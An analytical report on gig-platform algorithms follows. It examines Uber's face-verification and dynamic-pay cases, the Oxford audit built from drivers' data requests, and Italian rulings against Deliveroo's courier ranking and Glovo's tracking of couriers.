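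If those records are complete, Manjang was right that Uber had failed to recognise him but was mistaken about how it happened. He could hardly have known this, because Uber had told him he had failed a face check and its support staff could not see the face-check records. Uber disclosed the McFly rule only after the first hearing, in May 2022.

Manjang's lawyers disputed the records, saying that the app sometimes made him retake a selfie and that these attempts were missing from them. Uber's witness replied that such attempts were checks that had not worked and had no consequences for the courier. The judge twice refused to throw out the claim. She called the records "only one piece of the puzzle" and found it still unclear how far face checks had contributed to his removal.

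Uber also admitted that its staff had never sent Manjang's complaint to the team that should have reviewed it. The company could not establish what review, if any, had taken place in May 2021. As in the Amsterdam cases, Uber had a procedure for human review but could not show that anyone had followed it.

The tribunal set aside 17 days in November 2024 for the full hearing, but Uber and Manjang settled in March of that year. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, and the ADCU had helped to pay for the case. Manjang still worked for Uber Eats, and according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*, the company never fully explained to him how it came to restore his access.

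No tribunal found that the face checks were discriminatory, although BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* opened by saying that "racially discriminatory" checks (the quotation marks are the BBC's) had kept the driver from working. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because 17 days in court would cost more than the payout. Claimants have reasons to settle too. In slides for the Discrimination Law Association, the EHRC warned that such cases may need data scientists and that employment tribunals do not award costs to the winner.

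### From one error to a difference between groups

Raja's and Manjang's accounts are strong evidence that the check made an error in their own cases, because each man knew who had taken the selfie. Uber eventually agreed with Raja and thought Manjang was probably right. But neither man could know how often the check failed other people.

The ADCU's president, Yaseen Aslam, argued that Microsoft's facial recognition software failed darker-skinned workers more often. Computer Weekly's *Unionised drivers call on Microsoft to suspend Uber's Face API licences* quotes him as saying that 94 per cent of London's licensed private hire drivers are from ethnic minorities, and that the software fails for up to 20 per cent of women and people of colour.

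The first figure makes the union's cases harder to interpret, because even if the check worked equally well for everyone, there would be a 65 per cent chance that seven drivers picked at random all came from ethnic minorities. The second figure appears to come from a 2018 MIT study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photo, whereas Uber's check compares two photos. The study was a good reason to investigate Uber's check, but it did not measure the check's error rate.

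Another union, the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain, claimed that the algorithm was five times more likely to get darker-skinned workers dismissed, according to Law Society of Ireland's *Union battles Uber over face-technology system* (2021). The union also said that at least 35 other drivers had lost their accounts by mistake. Uber called the union's claims "completely unfounded", according to IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software*.

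Testing the fivefold claim would require the number of checks and wrongful failures in each group. Suppose 90 minority workers and 10 white workers prove that Uber wrongly rejected them. If the minority workers took 940,000 selfies and the white workers 60,000, the minority workers would have the lower error rate, about 1 in 10,400 compared with 1 in 6,000, despite having nine times as many proven cases. Only Uber holds the real counts. Manjang's lawyers asked it for pass rates for both kinds of check and received a partial reply that his barrister called "at best selective".

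A real difference between groups could also have several causes. *FRTE Demographics*, from NIST, the US standards institute that tests face recognition software, notes that under-exposed photos of dark-skinned people raise the rate of false non-matches, so poor lighting can create a disparity. Human reviewers may be worse at recognising faces of another race, as Manjang's barrister argued. If Uber checks one group more often, that group will have more wrongful rejections even if the checks are equally accurate for everyone. Manjang alleged this too, though Uber's lawyers called it speculation because he named no white colleague for comparison. In British law, a claimant must prove that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage but need not prove the reason.

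*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) compared how often five commercial products wrongly rejected people from different groups. The 3,991 participants photographed their faces and identity cards on their own phones. The products wrongly rejected between 10.5 and 53.1 per cent of them, although these figures include problems with the documents as well as the faces. One product rejected Black and darker-skinned participants more often than chance would explain. The most accurate product showed no significant difference between groups. Three others came close to the limit for the darkest skin tones without crossing it, and with only 576 people in that group, the researchers could not rule out chance. Seven or 35 complaints are therefore too few to settle whether a face check rejects darker-skinned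 people more often.

### Drivers in India and the evidence since

For MIT Technology Review's *Uber's Facial Recognition Is Locking Indian Drivers Out of Their Accounts* (2022), reporters surveyed 150 of Uber's around 600,000 drivers in India. Almost half said that problems with a selfie had locked them out temporarily or permanently. Many blamed a haircut or a beard, and about a quarter blamed poor light. The survey gives a reliable national rate only if the 150 drivers were a representative sample, and those who had been locked out may have been keener to take part. After hearing Uber's side, the magazine also removed the article's opening story.

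The drivers' experience with lighting is more informative. Santosh Kumar, a driver in Hyderabad, said when the app asked for a selfie after dark, he had to pull over under a streetlight or risk rejection. More than a dozen drivers described similar searches for better light. If a driver fails the check in the dark and then passes under a lamp, the light is a likely cause, because his face and profile photo have not changed. Workers can run this kind of test themselves, without data about anyone else.

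Uber replied that it never deactivates a driver based on face recognition alone, and that at least two people check every mismatch. The software may have particular trouble with Indian faces. In a 2021 test on photos of 32,184 Indian election candidates, Microsoft's tool found no face in more than 1,000 of them, the worst result of the four products tested. But finding a face is only the first step of a check, and the test did not measure how often the tool failed to match two photos of the same person.

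Face recognition has improved since these cases. In slides, Grother of NIST reports large and lasting falls in false rejections between 2017 and 2026, but warns that organisations may keep using old algorithms. Human reviewers caused the failure in Uber's records that affected Manjang, so better software would not have prevented it.

A clearer notice might have helped Manjang more. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), a study of Indian gig work, criticises one-line "policy violation" messages and proposes that platforms show workers the evidence and an appeal button on the same screen. Such a notice could have shown him the dark selfie from December. But in the study's mock-up, the platform stores selfies for only 90 days, so his would have been deleted two months before Uber removed him. Deleting face photos protects workers' privacy, but if a platform still counts a failed check after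 deleting the photo, the worker has no way to challenge it.

Uber still uses identity checks, and a page it last updated in October 2025 says that repeated verification of couriers helps to prevent fraud. The company told MIT Technology Review that it regularly tests, internally and with Microsoft, how well its face check works for people with different skin tones. Publishing those results, along with the number of people tested, could largely answer the unions' question.

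## Uber's pay algorithm reconstructed from drivers' data requests

An underpaid trip is harder to notice than a failed face check, but Uber's drivers used to be able to check their pay. In *The human price of dynamic pay*, a collection of case studies from Britain's Trades Union Congress (TUC), Sharp reports that Vladimir, who has worked for Uber in London since 2016, could once calculate exactly what Uber owed him by entering his miles and minutes in a spreadsheet. Uber paid by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London. Its software now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the locations, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber has not disclosed. Uber's share of the fare, called the take rate, therefore changes from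 trip to trip.

Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and later banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. One driver who asked learned that the passenger had paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32. Uber took half the fare on that trip, but a single trip doesn't show how often this happens.

A driver can't answer that question with a single access request either. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, asked the company for all his data after noticing that other drivers earned more than he did. He told Swissinfo in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that Uber refused or only partly met each request. Even a complete file would have covered only his own trips.

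In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) combined files that 258 British drivers obtained through data requests, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. The University of Oxford researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that backed the Amsterdam lawsuits over drivers removed for fraud. They know of only one earlier algorithm audit on this scale that used access requests, a German project on credit scores. Shipt shoppers and American drivers had no such right of access, so they had to pool their own pay records.

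### Turning the files into a data set

Each driver authorised Worker Info Exchange to request their data from Uber. For each driver, the company typically sent 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. To work out what the columns meant, the researchers used a guide that Uber supplied, compared the numbers with drivers' weekly earnings reports, and checked their interpretation with drivers and organisers. They also wrote a program that cleaned and joined the tables, and ran it on a single laptop in the non-profit's office. Before the data left the office, they removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's Uber ID with a code.

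The drivers helped decide what to measure. At a session with 15 of them, the researchers showed a graph with two lines for hourly pay. One line counted only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, as Uber does. The other also counted waiting time, and drivers called it "the real line". They suspected that Uber was taking more than 25 per cent, that waits were getting longer and that turning down trips led to fewer offers. The audit therefore examined hourly pay, Uber's take rate, waiting time and how well drivers could predict their pay. Without the drivers, the researchers might have accepted Uber's definition of working time and missed most of the fall in pay. Their influence also meant the audit looked mainly at things drivers already thought had got worse.

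The take rate was hard to calculate because Uber's files did not give each trip an ID number. One file listed trips and fares, another listed payments to the driver, and the researchers matched them by time. If the first file showed a £20 trip that ended at 18:42 and the second showed a £14.20 payment at the same time, they would treat the payment as the driver's pay for that trip and put Uber's take rate at 29 per cent.

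If this method often paired the wrong records, it would make take rates look more variable than they were. For example, matching a driver's pay for a short trip with the fare for a long one would make Uber's cut look very large. The older data provide a fairly good check. Until early 2022, the payments file also listed Uber's commission on each trip, and it always came to the advertised rate of 20 or 25 per cent.

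### The year without fares

Until February 2022, a field called "original fare" contained the price the passenger had paid, which the researchers confirmed with individual drivers. That month, the commission entries disappeared, and "original fare" apparently stopped showing the passenger's fare.

At the time, Uber was changing its payment arrangements, partly to comply with a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that its drivers were workers entitled to the minimum wage. Passengers now paid Uber instead of the driver, and the company told drivers that a service fee did not suit the new arrangement. When dynamic pricing began a year later, the field appeared to go back to its old meaning, which drivers and passengers again confirmed.

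The change may have been a side effect of the new accounting, and there is no evidence that Uber made it to frustrate an audit. But a researcher who relied on the field's name would have calculated a year of meaningless take rates. Binns and colleagues left out that year, the last before dynamic pricing, so they can compare the new take rates only with the fixed 25 per cent that applied until early 2022.

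Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a page recruiting drivers for a lawsuit, dates the start of variable commissions in Britain to 2022. If that is right, Uber's cut began to vary during the year for which the audit could not measure it.

The cutoff between "before" and "after" is also less clear outside London. Uber's *Your Guide to Upfront Pricing* (2023), last updated that January, describes the new pricing factors as already in use elsewhere in the country. Most of the audited drivers worked in London, so this affects a minority of trips. Because some of the "before" trips already had the new prices, the measured difference is probably smaller than the real one.

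### Hourly pay and waiting time

The missing fares did not affect the figures for hourly pay, which depend only on what Uber paid drivers and how long they worked. After adjustment for inflation, drivers' average pay fell 14 per cent, from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. Drivers paid for fuel, insurance and maintenance out of this.

These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and available, as an employment tribunal did. On Uber's definition, hourly pay fell only from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3 per cent. The parties still disagree about which definition is right. Binns and colleagues write that the Supreme Court upheld the tribunal's view. Uber commissioned a paper from the economist Oliver Hart, *Report on the Implications of Uber’s Paying the National Living Wage* (2023), and a summary of it treats the matter as open.

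Dividing hourly pay under the tribunal's definition by hourly pay under Uber's gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on trips or on the way to them. This share dropped from about 60 per cent before dynamic pricing to 53 per cent after, which suggests that most of the fall in pay came from longer waits and that pay for time spent driving changed much less.

This makes it harder to blame the pricing algorithm. Waits get longer when more drivers compete for the same passengers, and drivers at the session complained that Uber had recruited thousands of newcomers. Dynamic pricing could also lengthen waits if higher fares put passengers off. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the audit can't separate these causes, and they list changes in demand, traffic, the size of the workforce and drivers' own behaviour as other possible explanations.

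### A stable average and a changed distribution

The take rate is more closely tied to the algorithm, because the software sets both the fare and the driver's pay. After dynamic pricing, Uber's mean take rate was still 25 per cent, which supports the company's public statements that its average cut had not changed. But the median rose from 25 to 29 per cent. Uber frequently kept 40 to 50 per cent of a fare and sometimes more than half. On other trips, it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber also tended to keep a larger percentage of higher fares.

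The mean can stay the same while drivers lose money. In an invented example, a driver makes five trips, for which passengers pay £100 in total.

| Passenger's fare | Uber's cut at a fixed 25% | Variable take rate | Uber's cut at the variable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £1.25 | 0% | £0.00 |
| £10 | £2.50 | 15% | £1.50 |
| £10 | £2.50 | 29% | £2.90 |
| £25 | £6.25 | 36% | £9.00 |
| £50 | £12.50 | 45% | £22.50 |
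| **£100** | **£25.00** | **mean 25%, median 29%** | **£35.90** |

The five variable rates still average 25 per cent, but Uber now keeps £35.90 and the driver's pay falls from £75 to £64.10. The mean gives the £5 trip as much weight as the £50 trip, although each percentage point of commission on the £50 trip costs the driver ten times as much.

Andrew Brem, who runs Uber in Britain, said in TaxiPoint's *Dynamic pricing helps make more trips happen, says Uber UK chief* that the company's cut varies "from virtually zero to almost half, but this quickly averages out". This confirmed much of the spread that the audit had found. Whether the cut averages out depends on how the average is calculated. In the example, the mean of the five percentages has not changed, but a weekly statement that divided Uber's total cut by the total fares would show almost 36 per cent.

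Uber also treats discounts differently from Binns and colleagues, who calculate its cut from the full price of a trip because Uber chose to give the discount. In the weekly averages it shows drivers, Uber subtracts discounts and third-party fees first. Suppose a trip has a full price of £20, the passenger has a £4 discount and the driver receives £13. Uber's cut is £7 out of £20, or 35 per cent, at the full price, but £3 out of £16, or 19 per cent, after subtracting the discount. Both methods are defensible. Using the full price shows how much of the trip's listed value the driver received, while Uber's method is closer to what the company kept.

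The auditors also estimated how much of the fares Uber kept after paying drivers, for each hour a driver spent on trips. This rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 in January 2020 to February 2022 to £11.70 in March 2023 to October 2024. The earlier period includes the pandemic, and the auditors do not say in the paper whether they adjusted the figures for inflation, which was high between the two periods. If they did not, a good part of the increase may reflect rising prices.

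The University of Oxford's press release *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025) quotes Binns as saying that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The researchers grouped trips by Uber's percentage cut and found that where the cut was larger, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less. But a large cut means that the fare was high compared with the driver's pay, so even if fares and pay varied independently, the trips with the largest cuts would tend to combine high fares with low pay. To test the claim, the researchers would need to group trips by fare and check whether pay fell as fares rose. Their results do show that a higher fare no longer guarantees the driver more money, as it did under a fixed commission.

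The same press release reports that Uber's commission rose from about 25 to 29 per cent, without mentioning that these figures are medians. Most readers would take them for averages, but the average commission had not changed.

### Which drivers lost

Averages across all drivers can also change because different people are driving, so Binns and colleagues looked separately at 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before dynamic pricing to a year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. This is the audit's best evidence that the fall was widespread, because low-paid newcomers cannot have caused it and random variation in individual drivers' pay is very unlikely to produce such an uneven split.

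The average for these 114 drivers fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The paper describes this as a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but the drop of £1.45 is less than half the £3.14 drop among all drivers. The most likely explanation is that the researchers adjusted only the all-driver figures for inflation. If so, the group's real loss was larger than £1.45, and some of the 21 drivers who appeared to gain may have lost money in real terms.

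Before dynamic pricing, the eventual winners and losers earned similar amounts, and the two groups did not differ clearly in hours worked or years of experience. The winners accepted somewhat more of the trips Uber offered them, and more of their trips had take rates near 24 per cent. These differences were small, and drivers who get better offers will naturally accept more of them, so the winners' higher acceptance rate is weak evidence for some drivers' suspicion that Uber rewards them for accepting trips.

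Drivers had also complained that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. To test this, the researchers trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 details such as distance, duration and time of day, and used it to predict pay in a later year. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on trips from 2021 scored 0.84 on trips from 2022, but one trained on trips from 2022 scored −54 on trips from 2023.

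Sharp's report for the TUC concludes that predictability "collapsed", but other scores in the audit do not fit this. A model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 on 2024 trips. If the new system had made old experience useless, these models should have failed too. A score as extreme as −54 may come from a few very large prediction errors, or from a field whose meaning changed, as the fare field's did in 2022. A model trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips, so pay under the new system followed regular patterns. An individual driver would still find these patterns hard to learn without thousands of other people's trips to study.

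### How far the audit represents Uber's drivers

The 258 volunteers make up about 0.25 per cent of Uber's roughly 100,000 drivers in Britain. They had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against the company's practices, so they may have had more trouble with Uber than most. Binns and colleagues compared the volunteers' ages with other sources and found that 58 per cent were under 40, close to the 52 per cent in a 2019 study that used Uber's own records but well above the 32 per cent among all London private hire drivers. The similarity to the 2019 study is only mildly reassuring, because a sample with a typical age profile can still contain too many unhappy drivers.

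The sample is better evidence for the spread of take rates than for the share of drivers who lost income. Drivers don't set take rates and mostly could not see them, so volunteering alone is unlikely to have produced such a wide spread, and Brem has since described much the same range. But drivers whose pay had fallen had more reason to volunteer, which could have inflated the share who lost income.

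Uber rejected the audit. "We do not recognise the figures in this report," a spokesperson said in TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The spokesperson added that British drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier, and that drivers get a weekly breakdown of what they and Uber each received. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls, if there are more drivers or they work longer hours. Uber did not give an hourly pay figure that included waiting time.

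Pooling access requests gave the auditors records from inside Uber's systems that they could not have obtained by watching the app. Uber still decides what the files contain, however, as the fare field showed. The method also required an organisation willing to spend years recruiting drivers, negotiating with platforms and complaining to regulators when the platforms did not reply properly. The researchers took legal advice on whether Uber could sue them over trade secrets, and concluded that the risk was low.

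### The collective action of 2026

In November 2025 Worker Info Exchange International, the non-profit's European arm, sent Uber a formal letter demanding that it stop using AI to set pay, according to *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025), an invitation from the European Trade Union Confederation. The organisation filed a collective action at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026. OECD's *Uber Drivers Sue Over Harmful Algorithmic Pay System* (2026) puts the number of drivers at more than 240,000, which is the size of the group the organisation wants to represent, not the number of people who complained.

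WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* (extract from a summons in a collective action) defines the group covered by the action as everyone who has completed at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in Britain, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland or Romania. The organisation argues that Uber sets pay and allocates trips by solely automated decisions, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. It also accuses Uber of training its algorithms on drivers' personal data without a valid legal basis and of unlawfully sending the data to the United States. It wants the court to order Uber to stop the automated decisions, destroy the data it used for its pricing models and compensate drivers.

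The organisation commissioned the economics consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses from trip records that drivers had obtained through access requests. In its preliminary report, Oxera found that 48 per cent of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour overall, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, 66.7 per cent lost an average of £5,337 a year. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that the affected drivers lost €7.15 and £3.44 an hour after inflation.

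These averages cover only the drivers who lost income, and the extract does not include how much the other drivers gained. Among 100 typical drivers in the Dutch data, 48 would have lost a combined €360,000 or so a year. If the other 52 earned the same as before, the average loss across all 100 would be about €3,600. If the 52 gained an average of €6,930, the group would have broken even. In Britain, the drivers who gained would need to have gained about £10,700 each to offset the losses, which is much less plausible.

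The Dutch percentage is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Drivers' pay varies for many reasons, and if the changes were purely random, about half of drivers would earn less in the later period. Their average loss could still be large, because that average leaves out drivers who gained. So the finding that 48 per cent lost money doesn't show that dynamic pay reduced Dutch drivers' earnings in general. To show that, Oxera would need evidence that fewer drivers lost money, or that they lost less, in similar periods under the old system. The British figure is stronger, and it agrees in direction with the Oxford audit. But both rely on drivers who requested their data with the help of the same campaign, so they are not fully independent.

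The claimants also have a financial interest in a high estimate. Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, is paying for the case and may receive up to 25 per cent of the drivers' compensation if they win. These concerns don't make Oxera's figures wrong, but Uber's experts will presumably test them.

Uber denies the allegations, as Booth (2026) reports in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*. The claimants may also face a procedural obstacle before the court considers the algorithm. A month before they filed, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in a privacy case against Oracle and Salesforce that the Amsterdam appeal court had been too lenient in deciding whether a claimant organisation was representative, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026).

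### A malfunction or a conflict of interest?

The audit did not find that Uber's software had miscalculated anyone's pay. The software may well work as the company intends. Brem says that dynamic pricing is meant to maximize the chance that each trip happens, by finding prices that attract both passenger and driver. He presents Uber's varying cut as a normal result. Under the fixed commission, Uber and the driver both earned more when the fare went up. Now Uber can charge the passenger more without paying the driver more. If this is the problem, drivers have detected a conflict of interest rather than a software error.

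One driver's complaint shows how a deliberate rule can look like an error. Mehmet, another of the London drivers in Sharp's report, sometimes takes passengers to the airport on the M25 motorway, which is longer but faster than the route the app recommends. He says that Uber does not pay him for the extra miles and that its support staff never resolve his complaints. According to Uber's guide, a detour changes the driver's pay only if the trip is both longer and slower than estimated, so Mehmet's faster route does not qualify. The software seems to have applied the rule correctly, and Mehmet's objection is to the rule itself. His objection is reasonable, since he pays for the extra fuel and the passenger wanted to catch a flight.

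There is also a good case for calling dynamic pay a fault, because a system can work as its deployer intends and still break the law. If the Amsterdam court finds that Uber sets pay by unlawful automated decisions, the drivers will have exposed a breach. The OECD's incident monitor has already logged the lawsuit, although the drivers allege lost income and violations of their rights, not a technical failure.

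Uber told drivers in its guide that the new factors would make some prices "slightly higher" and others "slightly lower", but 93 of 114 drivers ended up earning less per hour. If dynamic pricing caused much of that fall, its effect was quite different from what Uber had described. Uber might not have planned this. Software that learns which offers drivers accept could learn to offer less to those who rarely refuse, without anyone at the company deciding to pay them less.

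Whether Uber's software does this is in dispute. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in February 2024 that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers based on their preferences or "behavioral patterns". In Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’*, a spokesperson replied that Khosrowshahi had not been referring to individual prices and that it was "categorically false" to suggest the algorithm used personal data to set them. A direct test would compare what Uber offered different drivers for the same trip at the same moment. Such pairs would be rare with 258 volunteers among 100,000 drivers, so drivers would need a much larger pool of records or an order forcing Uber to disclose its records.

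The conflict-of-interest reading fits the current evidence on pay better, because Uber knows that its cut varies widely and defends the practice. It also helps explain why the audit has changed so little. A company usually wants to hear about a malfunction that costs it money, but it has much less reason to correct a profitable system. Around the beginning of 2025, Uber started showing drivers its average cut for the week, but it still does not show its cut on each trip, and it has kept dynamic pricing.

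The drivers' legal argument does not quite match their complaint about low pay. Article 22 restricts how a company makes decisions, and low pay alone does not violate it. The court could rule either way on Uber's system, whether most drivers had gained or lost from it. If the drivers win, they may receive compensation and an end to automated pay-setting. Uber could then return to a published rate per mile and per minute, which drivers could check with a spreadsheet, but set that rate lower than before.

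## Courier ranking and tracking at Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy

Food couriers in Bologna could learn much of how Deliveroo ranked them from its help pages, whereas Uber's drivers needed thousands of files to reconstruct how the company paid them. In December 2019 three local unions from the Italian confederation CGIL sued Deliveroo's Italian company, arguing that the ranking penalised couriers who went on strike. Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the labour court's ruling of 31 December 2020, describes the system in detail.

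### How Deliveroo's ranking worked

Every Monday, Deliveroo let couriers book work sessions for the following week in three stages. The 15 per cent with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. The later groups could choose only from the sessions that were left.

A courier's group depended on two scores, which the software calculated from the courier's last 14 working days. The reliability score fell if the courier booked a session and did not log in within 15 minutes of its start. The participation score reflected how often the courier was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays.

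Antonio Prisco, a courier who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He said he could book as many as 40 hours a week in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third. After he cancelled some weekend sessions late one July, his reliability dropped from 86 to 81 per cent and he fell from the second group to the third. These figures come from one courier, but Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, agreed that couriers in the first group had more choice.

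A courier who joined a strike during a session he had booked would lose points for not logging in. Deliveroo replied that he could log in and refuse every order. But the app accepted log-ins only from inside the delivery zone, so a courier who was on strike, ill or looking after a sick child would still have had to go there to avoid losing points. Deliveroo also said a striker could cancel at any time before the session started without harming his scores. The court answered that this would give the company time to replace him, which would defeat the strike.

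The two sides disagreed about whether cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice lowered a courier's scores. Deliveroo denied it, but warned couriers on its website that the day would count among the 14 days in the calculation and might lower their statistics. If a courier cancelled a Saturday evening session that morning, Saturday would count as a day without peak-time work and could push out an older, better day. Madelli first testified that late cancellation made no difference to reliability, then accepted that it could occasionally lower participation.

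Each group held a fixed share of the workforce, so a strike that everyone joined would probably have left the order of couriers much the same. Strikers would have lost their places mainly if others kept working, which the first couriers a union approaches have to expect. Silvia Simoncini, an official of one of the unions, testified that whenever the union proposed a strike, couriers raised the fear of losing their places.

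### A ruling without the code

Deliveroo never showed the court how its software calculated the scores, and the judge held this against the company because it had the information. In Italian discrimination cases, claimants only have to present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. The unions had the standard contract, the help pages and their witnesses, and did not have to identify a courier who had lost work after a strike.

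Madelli's testimony also hurt Deliveroo's case. He said that the company corrected a courier's statistics in two situations, when an accident prevented the courier from working consecutive shifts and when Deliveroo's site crashed. Staff then used a program that simulated the courier's attendance. The judge concluded that Deliveroo could take off its "blindfold" when it wanted to, and had deliberately chosen to ignore all other reasons for absence.

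The court found indirect discrimination, because Deliveroo's apparently neutral rule treated a courier who missed a session for a trivial reason the same as one who was ill or on strike. The company argued that its couriers were self-employed and that booking was optional, since they could log in without one if a zone had space. But bookings could fill most or all of the places, and Prisco said he had never found a free place.

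The 2021 article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* calls this probably the first European court decision on algorithmic discrimination. The evidence showed clearly what the rule did but little about how much harm it caused, because the unions had no count of strikers who had lost hours. They needed such a count less than Uber's drivers did in the dispute over face checks, because a rule that deducts points for absence disadvantages strikers by its own terms.

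The ruling is often linked to the wrong software. Wray's *Italian Union Hails Court Victory over ‘Discriminatory’ Deliveroo Algorithm* names the algorithm as "Frank", but the judge condemned the booking system. Deliveroo had told the court that Frank assigned orders and had nothing to do with the statistics. Checking Frank would therefore not have shown whether Deliveroo had fixed the problem.

Deliveroo had dropped the ranking before the ruling. It told couriers that from 2 November 2020 their statistics would no longer affect when they could book, and asked the court to close the case. The judge refused because the company still denied discrimination and the unions wanted damages. She ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 plus costs, and to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The change came almost eleven months after the unions filed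 the lawsuit, which may have hastened it, but Deliveroo never said so.

### The 2021 decisions and a message to a dead courier

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, inspected Foodinho, the Italian company of the Spanish delivery platform Glovo, in July 2019 and fined it €2.6 million on 10 June 2021. According to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021), the authority also told Foodinho to change how it processed couriers' data and to check that its booking and order-assignment algorithms did not discriminate. The Garante issued a separate decision against Deliveroo on 22 July (Garante Privacy, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021).

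Foodinho challenged its fine, and a Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022. Italy's Supreme Court overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not take the case back to the lower court, so the original decision became final.

While the decision was still annulled, the authority investigated Foodinho again after a courier's death. On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while making a delivery for Glovo. Two days later, a message to his account said that Glovo had deactivated it because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. His family made the message public, and the authority opened an inquiry after reading the press reports, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024).

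Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the message was sent because of "human error". The authority disagreed. The employee had disabled the account by hand, but Glovo's system sent the same text after every change to an account's status, whatever the reason. A manager had told the employee to do the same "as for the others", which the authority took as a sign that the company had handled similar cases this way before.

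The text was also misleading for living couriers because it presented the removal as final and did not mention that they could contest it. Foodinho said it restored accounts when a courier gave a satisfactory explanation or supplied a missing document. In 2022 the company deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861. Many of these couriers could have seen that the message was wrong or incomplete in their own case, but the message to Galassi was the one that newspapers reported and that led to the inspection.

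### Recording what the courier app sends

*Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems* (Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of Glovo's app, conducted from the outside by the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), a research centre in Brussels, and a technical team led by Claudio Agosti. This work continues under the name Reversing.works. According to ETUI's summary, the team found that Foodinho tracked couriers' locations outside working hours and shared location data from both working and free time.

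Analysts usually study an app this way by sending a phone's internet traffic through a computer they control. They install a certificate on the phone that lets them read the encrypted messages, and record what the app sends, when, and to which server. If a courier's shift ends at 10 p.m. and the app sends his coordinates at 11:10 p.m., the analysts have direct evidence of tracking after work. They can repeat the test with the app in the background or closed.

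The audit of Uber's pay used access requests, which depend on what the company chooses to extract from its databases. A traffic recording shows what data leaves the phone, including data sent directly to other firms, even if the company doesn't mention it. But it can't show what happens after the data reaches the server, such as how the company calculates a score or whether it uses a location, and a few phones may not represent every version of the app.

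The authority could also examine the server. On 7 July 2023 it received a report about how the courier app handled personal data, and on 26 and 27 July it inspected the app and the systems behind it. The authority does not name who sent the report, but its inspection covered many of the issues that Agosti's team examined. The inspectors found that the app sent couriers' email addresses, phone numbers and ID numbers to Braze, a messaging company. It also sent ID numbers to two other outside services, mParticle and Google's Firebase.

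They also confirmed that GPS stayed on while the app was in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the courier had not opened the app. Foodinho stated in its privacy notice that it collected locations only during deliveries. The company replied that Google Maps, which was built into the app, gathered positions on its own schedule, and that Foodinho received them but did not use them. It added that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking.

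On that account, part of the tracking was a malfunction, but it also broke data protection law because couriers did not know about it. Tracking while the app was closed ended less than a month after the inspection. Foodinho said it had stopped the irregularities with outside services as soon as it learned of them, and had only made the data available to its contractors. *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, from EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls for more support for reverse engineering as a way to hold platforms to account.

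### The score nobody could explain

The inspectors saw two scores passing between the app and Glovo's servers. Couriers already knew about the "excellence score", which determined who booked shifts first. The other was called "rating", and Foodinho's representatives at first said they did not know what it meant.

They later explained that it belonged to a business model Glovo did not use in Italy. The system still calculated a rating for each Italian courier from customer feedback, but since 2021 the app had received a fixed value of 4.5 for all of them. Foodinho deleted this value in January 2024.

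A rating of 4.5 on one courier's phone could reasonably suggest a secret ranking, but the same rating on several other phones would make that less likely. The inspectors could check where the number came from because they had access to the server. The authority still found that the company had broken the law by attaching inaccurate and unnecessary data to its couriers. It did not find that any courier had lost a shift because of the rating.

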